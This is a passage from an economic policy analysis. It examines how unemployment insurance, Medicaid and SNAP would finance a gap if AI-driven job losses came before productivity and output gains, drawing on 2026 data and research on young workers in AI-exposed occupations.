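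The federal government recovers the principal by taxing the state's employers. Under the Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA), employers owe 6 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay but normally get a credit of 5.4 percent, as the IRS's *FUTA credit reduction* explains, so they pay 0.6 percent, or $42 a worker. If a state still has a loan on January 1 of two consecutive years and does not repay it by November 10 of the second, the credit shrinks by 0.3 points, and by another 0.3 points each further year the loan remains unpaid. Each reduction adds $21 a worker to the employers' tax, and the money goes toward the loan.

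In California, this process took more than two and a half years. The state started borrowing on June 3, 2020, still had a loan on January 1 of 2021 and 2022, and missed the repayment deadline in November 2022. Employers paid the first extra $21 a worker in January 2023. A state that began borrowing in a wave of AI layoffs would have a similar grace period. That would help it through the early part of the timing gap, but the tax would then rise every year even if the expected output had not arrived.

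The increase applies to every employer that pays FUTA tax in the state, including those that have never laid anyone off. Each owes the same $21 for every worker who earns at least $7,000. Firms with high turnover pay more, because the $7,000 base starts again with every new hire. Firms that employ few people pay the least relative to their output.

The federal loan account can run short too, which makes the Treasury the lender of last resort in a severe shock. At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the account owed the Treasury's general fund $15 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*. A second federal account, which helps pay for extended benefits, still had debt from the 2007 recession.

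### Three past insolvencies

UI trust funds have run out in large numbers three times since 1980, and each time the states ended up in a different place.

Two recessions in the early 1980s hit manufacturing hard, and about thirty states borrowed from the federal government to pay unemployment benefits. Outstanding loans peaked at roughly $13 billion around 1983. The heaviest borrowers included Pennsylvania, Illinois, Michigan and Ohio, where steel and car plants were closing. The loans had been interest-free, but Congress began charging interest on new ones in April 1982. It also offered easier repayment terms to states that improved their finances. Most states were out of debt by the late 1980s.

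States did this partly by raising taxes and partly by paying fewer people. Many required longer or better-paid work histories, or disqualified workers for longer if they had quit or been fired. About 44 percent of unemployed people drew regular state benefits in 1980, but only 29 percent did in 1984, when unemployment was slightly higher. The tighter rules explain only part of the drop, because jobs were also moving from unionized factories, where workers usually claimed benefits, to industries and regions where fewer did.

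Between 2007 and 2011, 35 states borrowed to pay unemployment benefits during the Great Recession and its aftermath, and federal loans peaked at more than $45 billion. Eight states also borrowed from private lenders, mostly by selling bonds to replace their federal loans at lower interest. At the end of 2013, more than four years after the recession ended, states still owed $20.7 billion to the federal government and an estimated $9.5 billion to private lenders. It took states until 2018 to repay nearly all of the federal debt. California, which had borrowed about $11 billion, was among the last to finish.

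This time states cut benefits openly. For half a century every state had offered up to 26 weeks. Starting in 2011, at least eight states shortened that maximum, including Michigan, Missouri and South Carolina, which cut it to 20 weeks. North Carolina made the deepest cuts. In 2013 it reduced the maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and tied the number of weeks to the unemployment rate, with a range of 12 to 20. The cuts got its employers out of federal debt sooner, with unemployed workers bearing much of the cost.

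**The pandemic.** States paid 5.1 million people a first unemployment check in the 2019 fiscal year and 29.7 million in 2020. The cost of regular state benefits rose from $27 billion to $125 billion. More than twenty states borrowed, and outstanding loans peaked at $54.7 billion at the end of April 2021. (The advances since January 2020 add up to $111.5 billion, but that figure counts money that states repaid and then borrowed again.)

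Most states were out of debt within about two years because employers rehired quickly and Congress sent states relief money in 2020 and 2021, which many of them put into their trust funds. With the quick rehiring, regular benefits cost only $22 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, less than before the pandemic. A wave of displacement would not necessarily be followed by quick rehiring or federal relief.

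| | Early 1980s | 2007 to 2011 | 2020 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that borrowed | About 30 | 35 | More than 20 |
| Peak federal loans | Roughly $13 billion | More than $45 billion | $54.7 billion |
| Time to repay | Most by the late 1980s | Nearly all by 2018 | Most within two years; California still owes |
| Benefits afterwards | Stricter eligibility | At least eight states cut the number of weeks | A few states cut weeks, including some that had no debt |

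Some later cuts had little to do with insolvency. Iowa, which had not needed a federal loan, cut its maximum benefit duration from 26 weeks to 16 in 2022. It also cut its taxable wage base from $39,500 in 2025 to $20,400 in 2026. Colorado, which had borrowed about $1 billion, raised its base in steps from $17,000 in 2022 to $30,600 in 2026.

Congress directly funded most unemployment benefits during the pandemic. It created temporary programs that added $600 and later $300 to weekly checks, covered self-employed people, and gave extra weeks of benefits to people whose state benefits had run out. U.S. Department of Labor figures imply that unemployment benefits of all kinds totaled about $850 billion over fiscal years 2020 and 2021, of which regular state benefits made up about $187 billion, or 22 percent. Congress acted within weeks in March 2020 because the emergency was obvious. It might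 not do anything comparable if layoffs spread through one office occupation after another while GDP was still growing.

### Where the funds stand in 2026

On January 1, 2026, 18 of the 53 UI programs (the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands) met the recommended minimum solvency multiple of 1.0, down from 31 in early 2020. Of the 35 that fell short, 23 had a multiple between 0.5 and 1.0, and 12 were below 0.5. All 53 programs together held $75.3 billion.

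The U.S. Department of Labor expects the average weekly benefit to be about $469 in the 2026 fiscal year, so a worker who draws it for 26 weeks costs about $12,200, and a million such workers cost about $12 billion. The states' combined reserves could pay for about six million extra claimants for the full 26 weeks if they were pooled. The actual number would be lower, because a state can't use another state's reserves and layoffs would not be spread across states in proportion to their reserves.

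The department projects that reserves, net of loans, will rise from $57 billion to $132 billion between the 2025 and 2031 fiscal years. This assumes that unemployment falls to 3.7 percent and stays there while the economy grows by about 3 percent a year. Claims so far are consistent with that assumption. *Unemployment claims drop to lowest since mid-July, though public anxiety remains* (Vacar, 2026) reports that new applications fell to 196,000 in one week of September 2026. But the projection depends on five more years of low unemployment and steady growth, and forecasters who expect rapid displacement expect much of it within those years.

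At the start of 2026, states owed the federal government $21.4 billion in unemployment insurance loans. California owed all but about $20 million of that, and the Virgin Islands, which had borrowed since 2009, owed the rest. The territory's employers faced a FUTA credit reduction every year from 2011 to 2025, according to *U.S. Virgin Islands Pays Off Outstanding UI Loans* (Coniglio, 2026), and the territory paid off the last of its loan in May 2026. New York used state budget money to pay off a loan of about $7 billion in 2025.

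Even after the pandemic, California's unemployment insurance (UI) taxes have not covered benefits. In 2024, a year without a recession, they brought in $4.8 billion while benefits cost $7.1 billion, according to *Unemployment Insurance* from CalTax, a taxpayer association that lobbies for lower business taxes. The California EDD notes that the state's employers have been on the highest tax schedule, with a 15 percent surcharge on top, since 2004. Experience rating therefore has almost no room left to raise revenue, and the taxable wage base will still be $7,000 in 2027.

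The extra tax on employers has therefore not reduced the loan, which stood at $17.8 billion at the end of 2020. CalTax's *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026) cites a state forecast of about $22 billion by the end of 2026. CalTax puts the extra tax at $5.97 billion, or about $315 for each of 19 million workers, which matches five years of credit reductions, counting 2026. Most of this money has in effect covered the yearly shortfall. Because the extra tax rises every year, the Labor Department still expects states' total loans to shrink, but only to $9.6 billion by the end of fiscal year 2031, eleven years after the pandemic layoffs, even without a new recession.

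For 2026, California's credit reduction reached 1.5 points, which makes the FUTA rate 2.1 percent, or $147 a worker. Once a state has had a loan on five consecutive January 1s, federal law can add a further charge, the benefit cost ratio add-on, which raises the tax toward what the state's benefits cost. California's add-on for 2026 was 3.8 points, which would have brought the rate to 5.9 percent, or $413 a worker. Across 19 million workers, the add-on alone would cost employers about $5 billion a year, roughly as much as all of California's own UI taxes.

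A state can ask the Labor Department to waive the add-on, but must apply by July 1 each year. Spidell's *FUTA rate waiver approved, avoiding large increase* (2025) reported that the department approved California's request for 2025 on November 10 of that year, and Equifax says the department has historically waived the charge. The 2026 decision was due after the repayment deadline of November 10, 2026, and the state posted its notice to employers on November 20. California EDD's *2026 Federal and State Payroll Taxes* had projected a rate of 2.1 percent, which assumes a waiver. Precedent makes that the much more likely outcome, but the final rate is not confirmed.

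A state qualifies for the waiver only if it has not recently weakened its fund, for example by raising benefits without raising taxes to match. California's maximum benefit has been $450 since 2005, and the debt makes it harder to raise.

The higher tax falls hardest on staffing firms. In *Is There Another UI Cost Reduction Waiver in California’s Future?*, written for the industry's trade association, Malara compares two firms that each place 500 workers. On 2025 wages, the California firm owes $63,000 in FUTA tax and the Oregon firm owes $21,000. These sums are small next to wages, and even $413 a worker would rarely determine whether a firm automates a job. Still, the tax creates an awkward incentive, because an employer can avoid it by employing fewer people.

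### Why UI fits lasting displacement badly

Unemployment insurance is the largest automatic payment to people who lose their jobs, but only about three in ten unemployed people receive it. The U.S. Department of Labor projects that in fiscal year 2026 about 2 million people will be drawing benefits at any time, or about 1.3 percent of the 155.5 million workers the system covers. At a 4 percent unemployment rate, roughly 6.8 million people are out of work.

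Unemployed people go without unemployment insurance (UI) for several reasons. People who quit usually don't qualify, and neither do graduates looking for a first job or parents returning to work after years at home. Some earned too little in the past year or were self-employed. Others never apply, often because they assume they would be turned down, and some have already used up their weeks of benefits. If AI keeps acting mainly through slow hiring, these groups will grow, and a large rise in joblessness might barely raise UI spending.

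For people who do qualify, a weekly cap can limit benefits. A worker on $100,000 a year earns about $1,920 a week, so California's $450 maximum replaces 23 percent of her pay. A worker on $40,000 gets about half of her pay. If layoffs reached well-paid office staff, governments would therefore lose a lot of income tax but pay comparatively little in benefits per person. The households would absorb most of the loss and spend less.

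The time limit on benefits matters most for the gap before productivity gains arrive. Claimants draw benefits for about 15 weeks on average. Even in a strong labor market, about 2 million people a year use up their benefits, compared with 5.8 million who start a claim. About a dozen states now cap benefits at fewer than 26 weeks, and Florida and North Carolina stop at 12 when unemployment is low. A laid-off claims processor who needs a two-year course to become a nurse would run out of benefits before the end of her first year.

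A permanent program called Extended Benefits can add 13 weeks of benefits, or 20 in some states, when a state's unemployment is high. The state and the federal government normally split the cost equally. The program's triggers were designed for recessions. The basic trigger requires that people drawing regular benefits make up at least 5 percent of covered workers, and that this rate be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

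A state with lasting displacement could fail both tests. People who have used up their regular weeks drop out of the count, so the rate can fall while joblessness stays the same. And if the rate rises to 6 percent and stays there, by the third year it is no higher than in the previous two, and the extra weeks stop. States can adopt another trigger based on total unemployment, but it also requires a rise. After the Great Recession, Congress had to let states compare their rates with a third earlier year to keep the program running. The Labor Department expects to spend nothing on Extended Benefits through 2031.

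When unemployment insurance ends, some people take worse jobs and some leave the labor force. Others move to disability insurance or early retirement, which can last for decades. Many households turn to Medicaid and SNAP.

### Medicaid

Medicaid and SNAP depend on a household's current income, so people who lose their jobs can qualify without proving that the loss was involuntary. These programs also tend to start later than UI, because unemployment benefits count as income. In the 40 states that have expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, a single adult qualifies with an income of up to about $1,800 a month in 2026. California's maximum unemployment benefit is $1,950 a month, so a single worker who receives it has too much income for Medicaid until her benefits run out. Larger households have higher limits and may qualify at once.

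For about the first six months after a layoff, the unemployment trust fund, financed by taxes on employers, pays the worker's benefits. The cost then shifts to the state's general budget, which begins paying its share of her health insurance while also going without her income tax.

Enrollment in benefit programs can stay high for years. Medicaid added roughly 10 million people between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2011. SNAP grew from 26 million participants in fiscal year 2007 to almost 48 million in 2013, four years after the recession ended. Congress and the states had loosened some of the rules, which explains part of the growth, but many families also stayed poor long after employers resumed hiring.

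The federal government pays a share of each state's Medicaid costs that depends on the state's income per person:

Federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income per person ÷ national income per person)²

The federal government pays 55 percent of the cost of covering people under Medicaid's older rules in a state with average per capita income, and about 71 percent (1 − 0.45 × 0.8²) in a state that is 20 percent poorer. No state gets less than 50 percent. For adults who qualify through the expansion, the federal share is 90 percent in every state. If covering a displaced worker costs $8,000 a year, the state pays $800 when she qualifies through the expansion. A state at the 50 percent minimum pays $4,000 when she is a very poor parent who qualifies under the older rules. In most of the ten states that have not expanded Medicaid, childless adults of working age don't qualify at any income unless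 they are disabled. Laying them off adds nothing to Medicaid spending, and many of them go without insurance.

The formula that sets the federal share of Medicaid costs would help states little if layoffs came before productivity gains. It uses a three-year average of income, and the data lag by several years. The shares for fiscal year 2026 are based on incomes from 2021 to 2023. If a state's income fell in 2027, the drop would first count in fiscal year 2030, with a weight of one third. The formula also compares states with each other, so a shock that reduced every state's income by the same proportion would not raise any state's share. Finally, it counts dividends and interest as well as wages. If a state's workers lost income while its shareholders gained the same amount, its measured income would not change, even though more people would be on Medicaid.

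In past recessions, Congress has covered this shortfall by temporarily raising the federal share, as in 2003, 2009 and 2020. The 2020 increase was 6.2 percentage points. Each increase required a new law, so none was an automatic stabilizer in the strict sense.

The 2025 budget law (the One Big Beautiful Bill Act) kept the 90 percent federal share for Medicaid expansion adults but tightened the rules for staying enrolled. By January 1, 2027, most states with the expansion must require these adults to show 80 hours a month of work, training, study or community service, or a monthly income of about $580. The federal government can give some states until the end of 2028. Parents of children aged 13 or under and people with serious health problems are among those exempt. States must also recheck expansion adults' eligibility every six months instead of once a year.

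Looking for work does not count toward Medicaid's 80-hour requirement. A displaced worker who is applying for jobs after her unemployment benefits have ended could lose Medicaid at the next check. The law also denies federal help with buying private insurance to people who lose Medicaid this way. A state can ask to exempt counties where unemployment is at least 8 percent, or one and a half times the national rate if that is lower. With national unemployment at 4 percent, the threshold is 6 percent. A county where people have stopped looking for work might not reach it, because they no longer count as unemployed.

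The law also makes it harder for states to pay their share of Medicaid, which many of them fund partly by taxing hospitals and other health care providers. Expansion states must lower the ceiling on most of these taxes from 6 percent of providers' revenue to 3.5 percent between the 2028 and 2032 fiscal years, and no state can introduce new ones. The CBO estimates that the law will cut federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years. Some of that cut also saves states money, because they pay nothing for people who drop off the rolls, but the rest leaves them with bills that the federal government used to cover.

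### Food aid

For most of its history, SNAP was nearly ideal for a state in fiscal trouble. The federal government paid for all of the benefits and half the cost of running the program, so a surge in applications brought federal money into the state, which had to pay only for some extra staff time.

The 2025 law ended that. States have paid 75 percent of the administrative costs since October 2026. From October 2027 most of them will also pay part of the benefits, on a scale that depends on how often they pay households too much or too little:

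| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6 percent | 0 percent |
| 6 to just under 8 percent | 5 percent |
| 8 to just under 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 percent or more | 15 percent |

The national error rate was 10.9 percent in the 2024 fiscal year, so many states would start near the top of the scale. (The states with the very highest rates can get a delay of up to two years, which rewards them for doing badly.)

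A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year and has a 9 percent error rate will owe $200 million. If layoffs raise its caseload by a quarter, it will owe $250 million. Under the old rules, it would have owed nothing in either case. Errors may also rise when understaffed offices receive many new applications. From the 2029 fiscal year, each state's share depends on its error rate three years earlier, so a rush of claims in 2028 could increase the state's share of the cost in 2031. A state that can't pay its share could make it harder to enroll, or leave the program, since participation is voluntary.

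SNAP has long limited adults without children to three months of benefits in three years unless they work or train for 80 hours a month. The new law raised the upper age for this rule from 54 to 64 and extended it to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. States could previously suspend the limit in places with too few jobs. Outside Alaska and Hawaii, they can now do so only where unemployment is above 10 percent, a level the national rate has passed only twice since the Second World War, in the early 1980s and in 2020.

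People drawing unemployment benefits are exempt from the three-month limit on food aid, so their three months start when UI stops. If a 58-year-old office worker who lives alone in a state with 26 weeks of UI finds neither a job nor a training place, her unemployment benefits end after six months and her food aid after about nine. Her Medicaid could end at the first eligibility check after that. The federal and state governments then spend little or nothing on her, which narrows the measured timing gap while her income is close to zero.

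## Do output gains arrive later than job losses?

When a firm does the same work with fewer people, its productivity rises as soon as they leave, but its total output does not. Suppose ten clerks at an insurer process 1,000 claims a week in 400 hours, or 2.5 claims an hour. With new software, five clerks process the same 1,000 claims in 200 hours. Output per hour doubles to five claims, while total output stays the same.

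Economists call output per hour labor productivity. Its link to total output is close to simple addition:

Growth of total output ≈ growth of output per hour + growth of hours worked

If output per hour rises by 3 percent because employers cut hours by 3 percent, total output stays flat. Governments tax output when people earn or spend it, so this kind of productivity gain gives them nothing more to tax. Growth in total output may arrive later than the job losses.

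### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a new technology put a lot of work into things they never sell, such as retraining staff, cleaning up data and rewriting procedures. GDP statistics count a new server or software license as investment but miss most of this other work. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that measured productivity therefore follows a J shape, understating true productivity in a technology's early years and overstating it later, when the reorganization starts to raise output.

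Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of services a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to reorganize the business around AI. Everyone else becomes 5 percent more productive in the second year and 15 percent more productive from the third year on.

| Year | Recorded output | Recorded output per employee | Output including the reorganization work |
|---|---|---|---|
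| Before | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 2 | $9.45 million | $94,500 | $10.45 million |
| 3 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $11.5 million |

Recorded output per employee falls by 10 percent in the first year and jumps by 22 percent in the third. If the reorganization is counted as investment, output never falls, and it rises by 10 percent in the third year. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting this kind of spending on computer hardware and software would have put American total factor productivity (TFP) 15.9 percent above its official level by the end of 2017. TFP measures the output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain.

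The dip alone doesn't open a timing gap, because all 100 people in the example keep their jobs and go on paying tax through both lean years. The government does lose corporate tax on the sales the firm gives up, a loss of at most $210,000 in the first year. In *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Gaudette and Moller (2026) expect a related loss, because businesses can deduct the cost of AI investments before the gains arrive.

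The firm could eventually serve its old customers with 87 people. If it dismissed the other 13 at the start, only 77 would be left to do the ordinary work while ten reorganized, and sales would fall by 23 percent. A firm that wants to keep its customers has good reason to delay the dismissals.

In July 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, described American firms in similar terms, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He said some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now, most haven't adopted it on any scale, and perhaps 10 percent have found large gains. Firms that are still experimenting add working hours, which supports wage tax revenue. So the J-curve delays output gains, but it usually delays layoffs too, except at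 firms whose managers cut staff before reorganizing.

### Why electric factories took forty years

The electric motor is the usual precedent for slow redesign. Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, noted that commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share reached half only around 1920.

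A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove its machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Owners built factories several stories high to keep the shafts short, and they placed machines close to the power rather than in the order of the work. The whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was needed. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved some power but brought few other benefits.

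The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the sequence of production, and repairing one part no longer stopped the rest. But this required new factories, and the old ones were still profitable. David credits the spread of these smaller motors with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP in the 1920s.

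American companies in 2026 have mostly not reorganized their work around AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. An insurer can give every clerk a chatbot and change little else, but if it lets software settle routine claims from start to finish, it needs new audit rules and someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

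Companies could redesign their work around AI much faster than factories did around electricity, because they need no new buildings. Electrification is also a poor precedent for job losses coming before output gains. Factory employment was about the same in 1929 as in 1919 while factory output grew strongly, so the redesign that saved labor raised output in the same years.

### A bottleneck in software

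AI has gone further in programming than in any other occupation, and programming shows what happens when a tool speeds up one step of a longer process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched their activity to records of their AI use. It compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

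Output rose much less. Developers using the tools started about 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps and no rise in total usage.

Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and decide what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula shows how strong the effect is. If C is the amount of coding, H is all the human work around it, and both start at 1 with equal weight, then

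Releases = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. Raising C to 2.8, a gain of 180 percent, lifts releases by 24 percent. Even unlimited coding would lift them by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration, but the result is close to the 30 percent that Demirer and colleagues observed.

With this gain, a software company can keep its programmers and release perhaps a quarter or a third more software, or release the same amount with up to 64 percent less coding time, if commits are a fair measure of the work. A company that can't sell more software has a reason to employ fewer programmers. Doing so immediately raises output per hour but leaves total output unchanged.

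### So-so automation

Some automation would add little output even if firms reorganized perfectly around it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the term "so-so technologies" for machines, such as automated customer service, that are just good enough to replace workers but only slightly cheaper. The displaced workers lose as much as they would to a much more productive machine, but the saving that could pay for new jobs elsewhere is small.

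If software replaces the worker whose job costs an employer $107,650 a year, the country gains whatever she produces in another job and loses whatever the software's chips, electricity and engineers would otherwise have produced. If she moves straight to an equally productive job, the country gains $7,650 a year when the software uses $100,000 of those resources a year, and $97,650 when it uses $10,000.

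With the $10,000 software, she could spend about 47 weeks out of work and looking for a job before the country's output for the year fell below its starting level. With the $100,000 software, she could spend less than four weeks. The employer saves money in both cases, so its decision to adopt the software doesn't show that total output will rise.

There are reasons to expect AI to be better than so-so. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements make models three times more efficient each year. If the whole cost of the software fell at that pace, software that costs $100,000 today would cost about $33,000 after a year and $11,000 after two. The cost would fall somewhat more slowly than that, because part of it is for fitting the software into the business.

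But falling software costs also create a timing problem. If an employer replaces a worker as soon as software becomes cheaper, the job disappears when the saving is smallest, and most of the gain comes later, as the software keeps getting cheaper. An employer that adopts slowly avoids this because the saving is already large by the time it lays anyone off.

Economists disagree about how much AI resembles this case. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) quotes Acemoglu's judgment that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks that current models perform, and reports that Brynjolfsson expects massive gains.

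### The case that there will be no gap

Optimists argue that firms buy AI because it saves money or improves what they sell, and that the savings create work for the people who lost their jobs. Shareholders spend or invest the money, or customers pay less and buy other things, and somebody has to produce what the money buys. The American labor market moves millions of people between employers every month, so they expect another million or two over several years to be barely noticeable.

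Some of the evidence fits this view. The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed credited their gains mainly to innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting, and a firm that uses AI to sell more has little reason to lay people off. Radiology is a common example. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that hospitals want more radiologists now that AI helps each one read more scans, although people once predicted that the profession would disappear. He also doubts that AI caused the layoffs technology companies blame on it, and thinks they hired too many people during the pandemic.

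Spending on AI has also raised output before any large productivity gain. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the data center boom. In the model, construction and equipment raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend, brought the effect to about 0.6 percent of GDP and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. So the AI boom is adding to tax revenue for now. Furman estimates that the effect would roughly reverse, faster than it built up, if the construction ended and the stock gains disappeared. If that happened before AI had made the rest of the economy more productive, a gap that the boom had hidden could open suddenly.

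The optimists' last claim is that the productivity gains have already begun.

### American productivity in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised its estimate for the third quarter sharply in December. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, where the preliminary figure had been 3.6 percent. Single quarters jump around, and the change over a year is a better guide:

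| Nonfarm business sector | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Total output, same period | 2.6% |
| Hours worked, same period | 0.2% |
| Output per hour, 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Output per hour, average since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity is growing much faster than it did in the 2010s and slightly faster than its long-run average. Hours worked have barely risen, so almost all output growth now comes from higher output per hour. But total output is still growing at a healthy pace, so the national figures don't resemble those of the insurer's claims department.

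To see where the growth comes from, economists split it up:

Growth of output per hour = TFP growth + the effect of more equipment per worker + the effect of a more skilled workforce

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also adjusts TFP for how hard firms run their existing staff and machines, because a busy factory looks more productive even without new technology. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that this adjusted measure grew by just 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent.

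The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) offers a hopeful explanation for the difference between output per hour and total factor productivity (TFP). Abdelrahman and Foerster think that heavy investment has given workers better tools and that broader efficiency gains may follow. They use a statistical model with data through 2025 to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a period of fast productivity growth. Based on output per hour, the chance is 57 percent; based on TFP, it is 21 percent. The two measures differed in much the same way in 1996 and 1997, when the computer boom had begun but nobody could yet be sure of it.

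Philip Luck, who wrote the CSIS analysis, thinks 2009 is a better comparison than the late 1990s, when output growth itself sped up to about 5 percent a year. Since 2022 output has grown at about its earlier pace while employers have added far fewer hours. Luck thinks this is because companies kept surplus workers through 2020 and 2021 and later let that surplus shrink. Industries that had kept the most surplus workers slowed their hours growth the most after 2022, and none of six measures of AI exposure (estimates of how much of an industry's work AI could do) predicted which industries slowed most. This is good evidence that AI did not cause the early pickup, but weaker evidence about 2026, because the detailed data on industry productivity end in 2024, before most companies had AI agents that could work on their own.

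The accounts are more compatible than they seem. Equipment per hour can rise even when investment slows, as long as hours slow more, so both better tools and a smaller workforce can raise output per hour. Other researchers also attribute little of the pickup to AI. Carollo and colleagues conclude that it mostly reflects factors older than generative AI, and International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that credits investment and heavier use of equipment and labor. Furman told Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. At the 2.1 percent annual growth he calculates, output per hour rose by about 14 percent over that time, so AI would account for less than a twentieth of the increase.

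On the other side, the Substack author aleximas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in individual tasks were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision. The strong third quarter that came later supports the new position, but it will take several more quarters to tell whether that strength will last.

The gains so far have gone mostly to profits. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent over the year while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent, and the labor share of nonfarm business output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since BLS's series began in 1947. (ITIF's model starts from 57 percent because it uses a different measure.) Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent. Nobody has shown that AI caused this shift, but the gains in 2026 are already going mostly to the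 kind of income that federal taxes capture least well.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If job losses come before output gains, they should appear first in occupations where AI can do much of the work. The most discussed evidence is from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the latest version of a study first released in August 2025. They use monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using published ratings of how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

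Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

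The job losses came from employers hiring fewer young people. Departures fell among young workers in the most exposed jobs at least as much as in the least exposed ones, whereas layoffs would have increased departures. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with those tasks, according to usage records for Anthropic's model Claude.

How much of this is due to AI is less clear. The authors reran the comparison for 22-to-25-year-olds, this time between the most and least exposed groups only, while holding other features of the occupations constant:

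| Held constant | Employment gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, as *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, an earlier paper by the same team (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), had already argued. Education explains about half of it, and with all three controls the remainder is not statistically distinguishable from zero. That could mean that something other than AI hurt young graduates. It could also mean that education is how AI affects them, since AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. The study can't separate these two readings, and it presents its results as descriptive rather than causal. Exposed and less exposed jobs were also diverging at times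 before ChatGPT, particularly in the pandemic.

National surveys show a weaker pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the federal household survey through September 2026 to compare young workers in exposed and other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. The number of young workers in exposed jobs had fallen roughly 12 percent in relative terms but was nearly unchanged in absolute terms. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who want a job but have stopped looking.

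Comparisons between employers give mixed results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews a study of American firms by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, again mostly through slower hiring. It also covers a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment in Denmark. Denmark may differ from the United States, but the result is a reason not to attribute every decline that began after 2022 to AI.

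Even if AI caused the entire gap in the ADP data, the shortfall would come to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups, and the shortfall in those groups was 21 points relative to their November 2022 numbers. The share of wages lost would be smaller, because young workers earn less than average. Total output kept growing throughout. So the evidence supports the claim that some hiring stops before AI has a visible effect on national output, but it does not yet show mass layoffs.

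### When jobs go first

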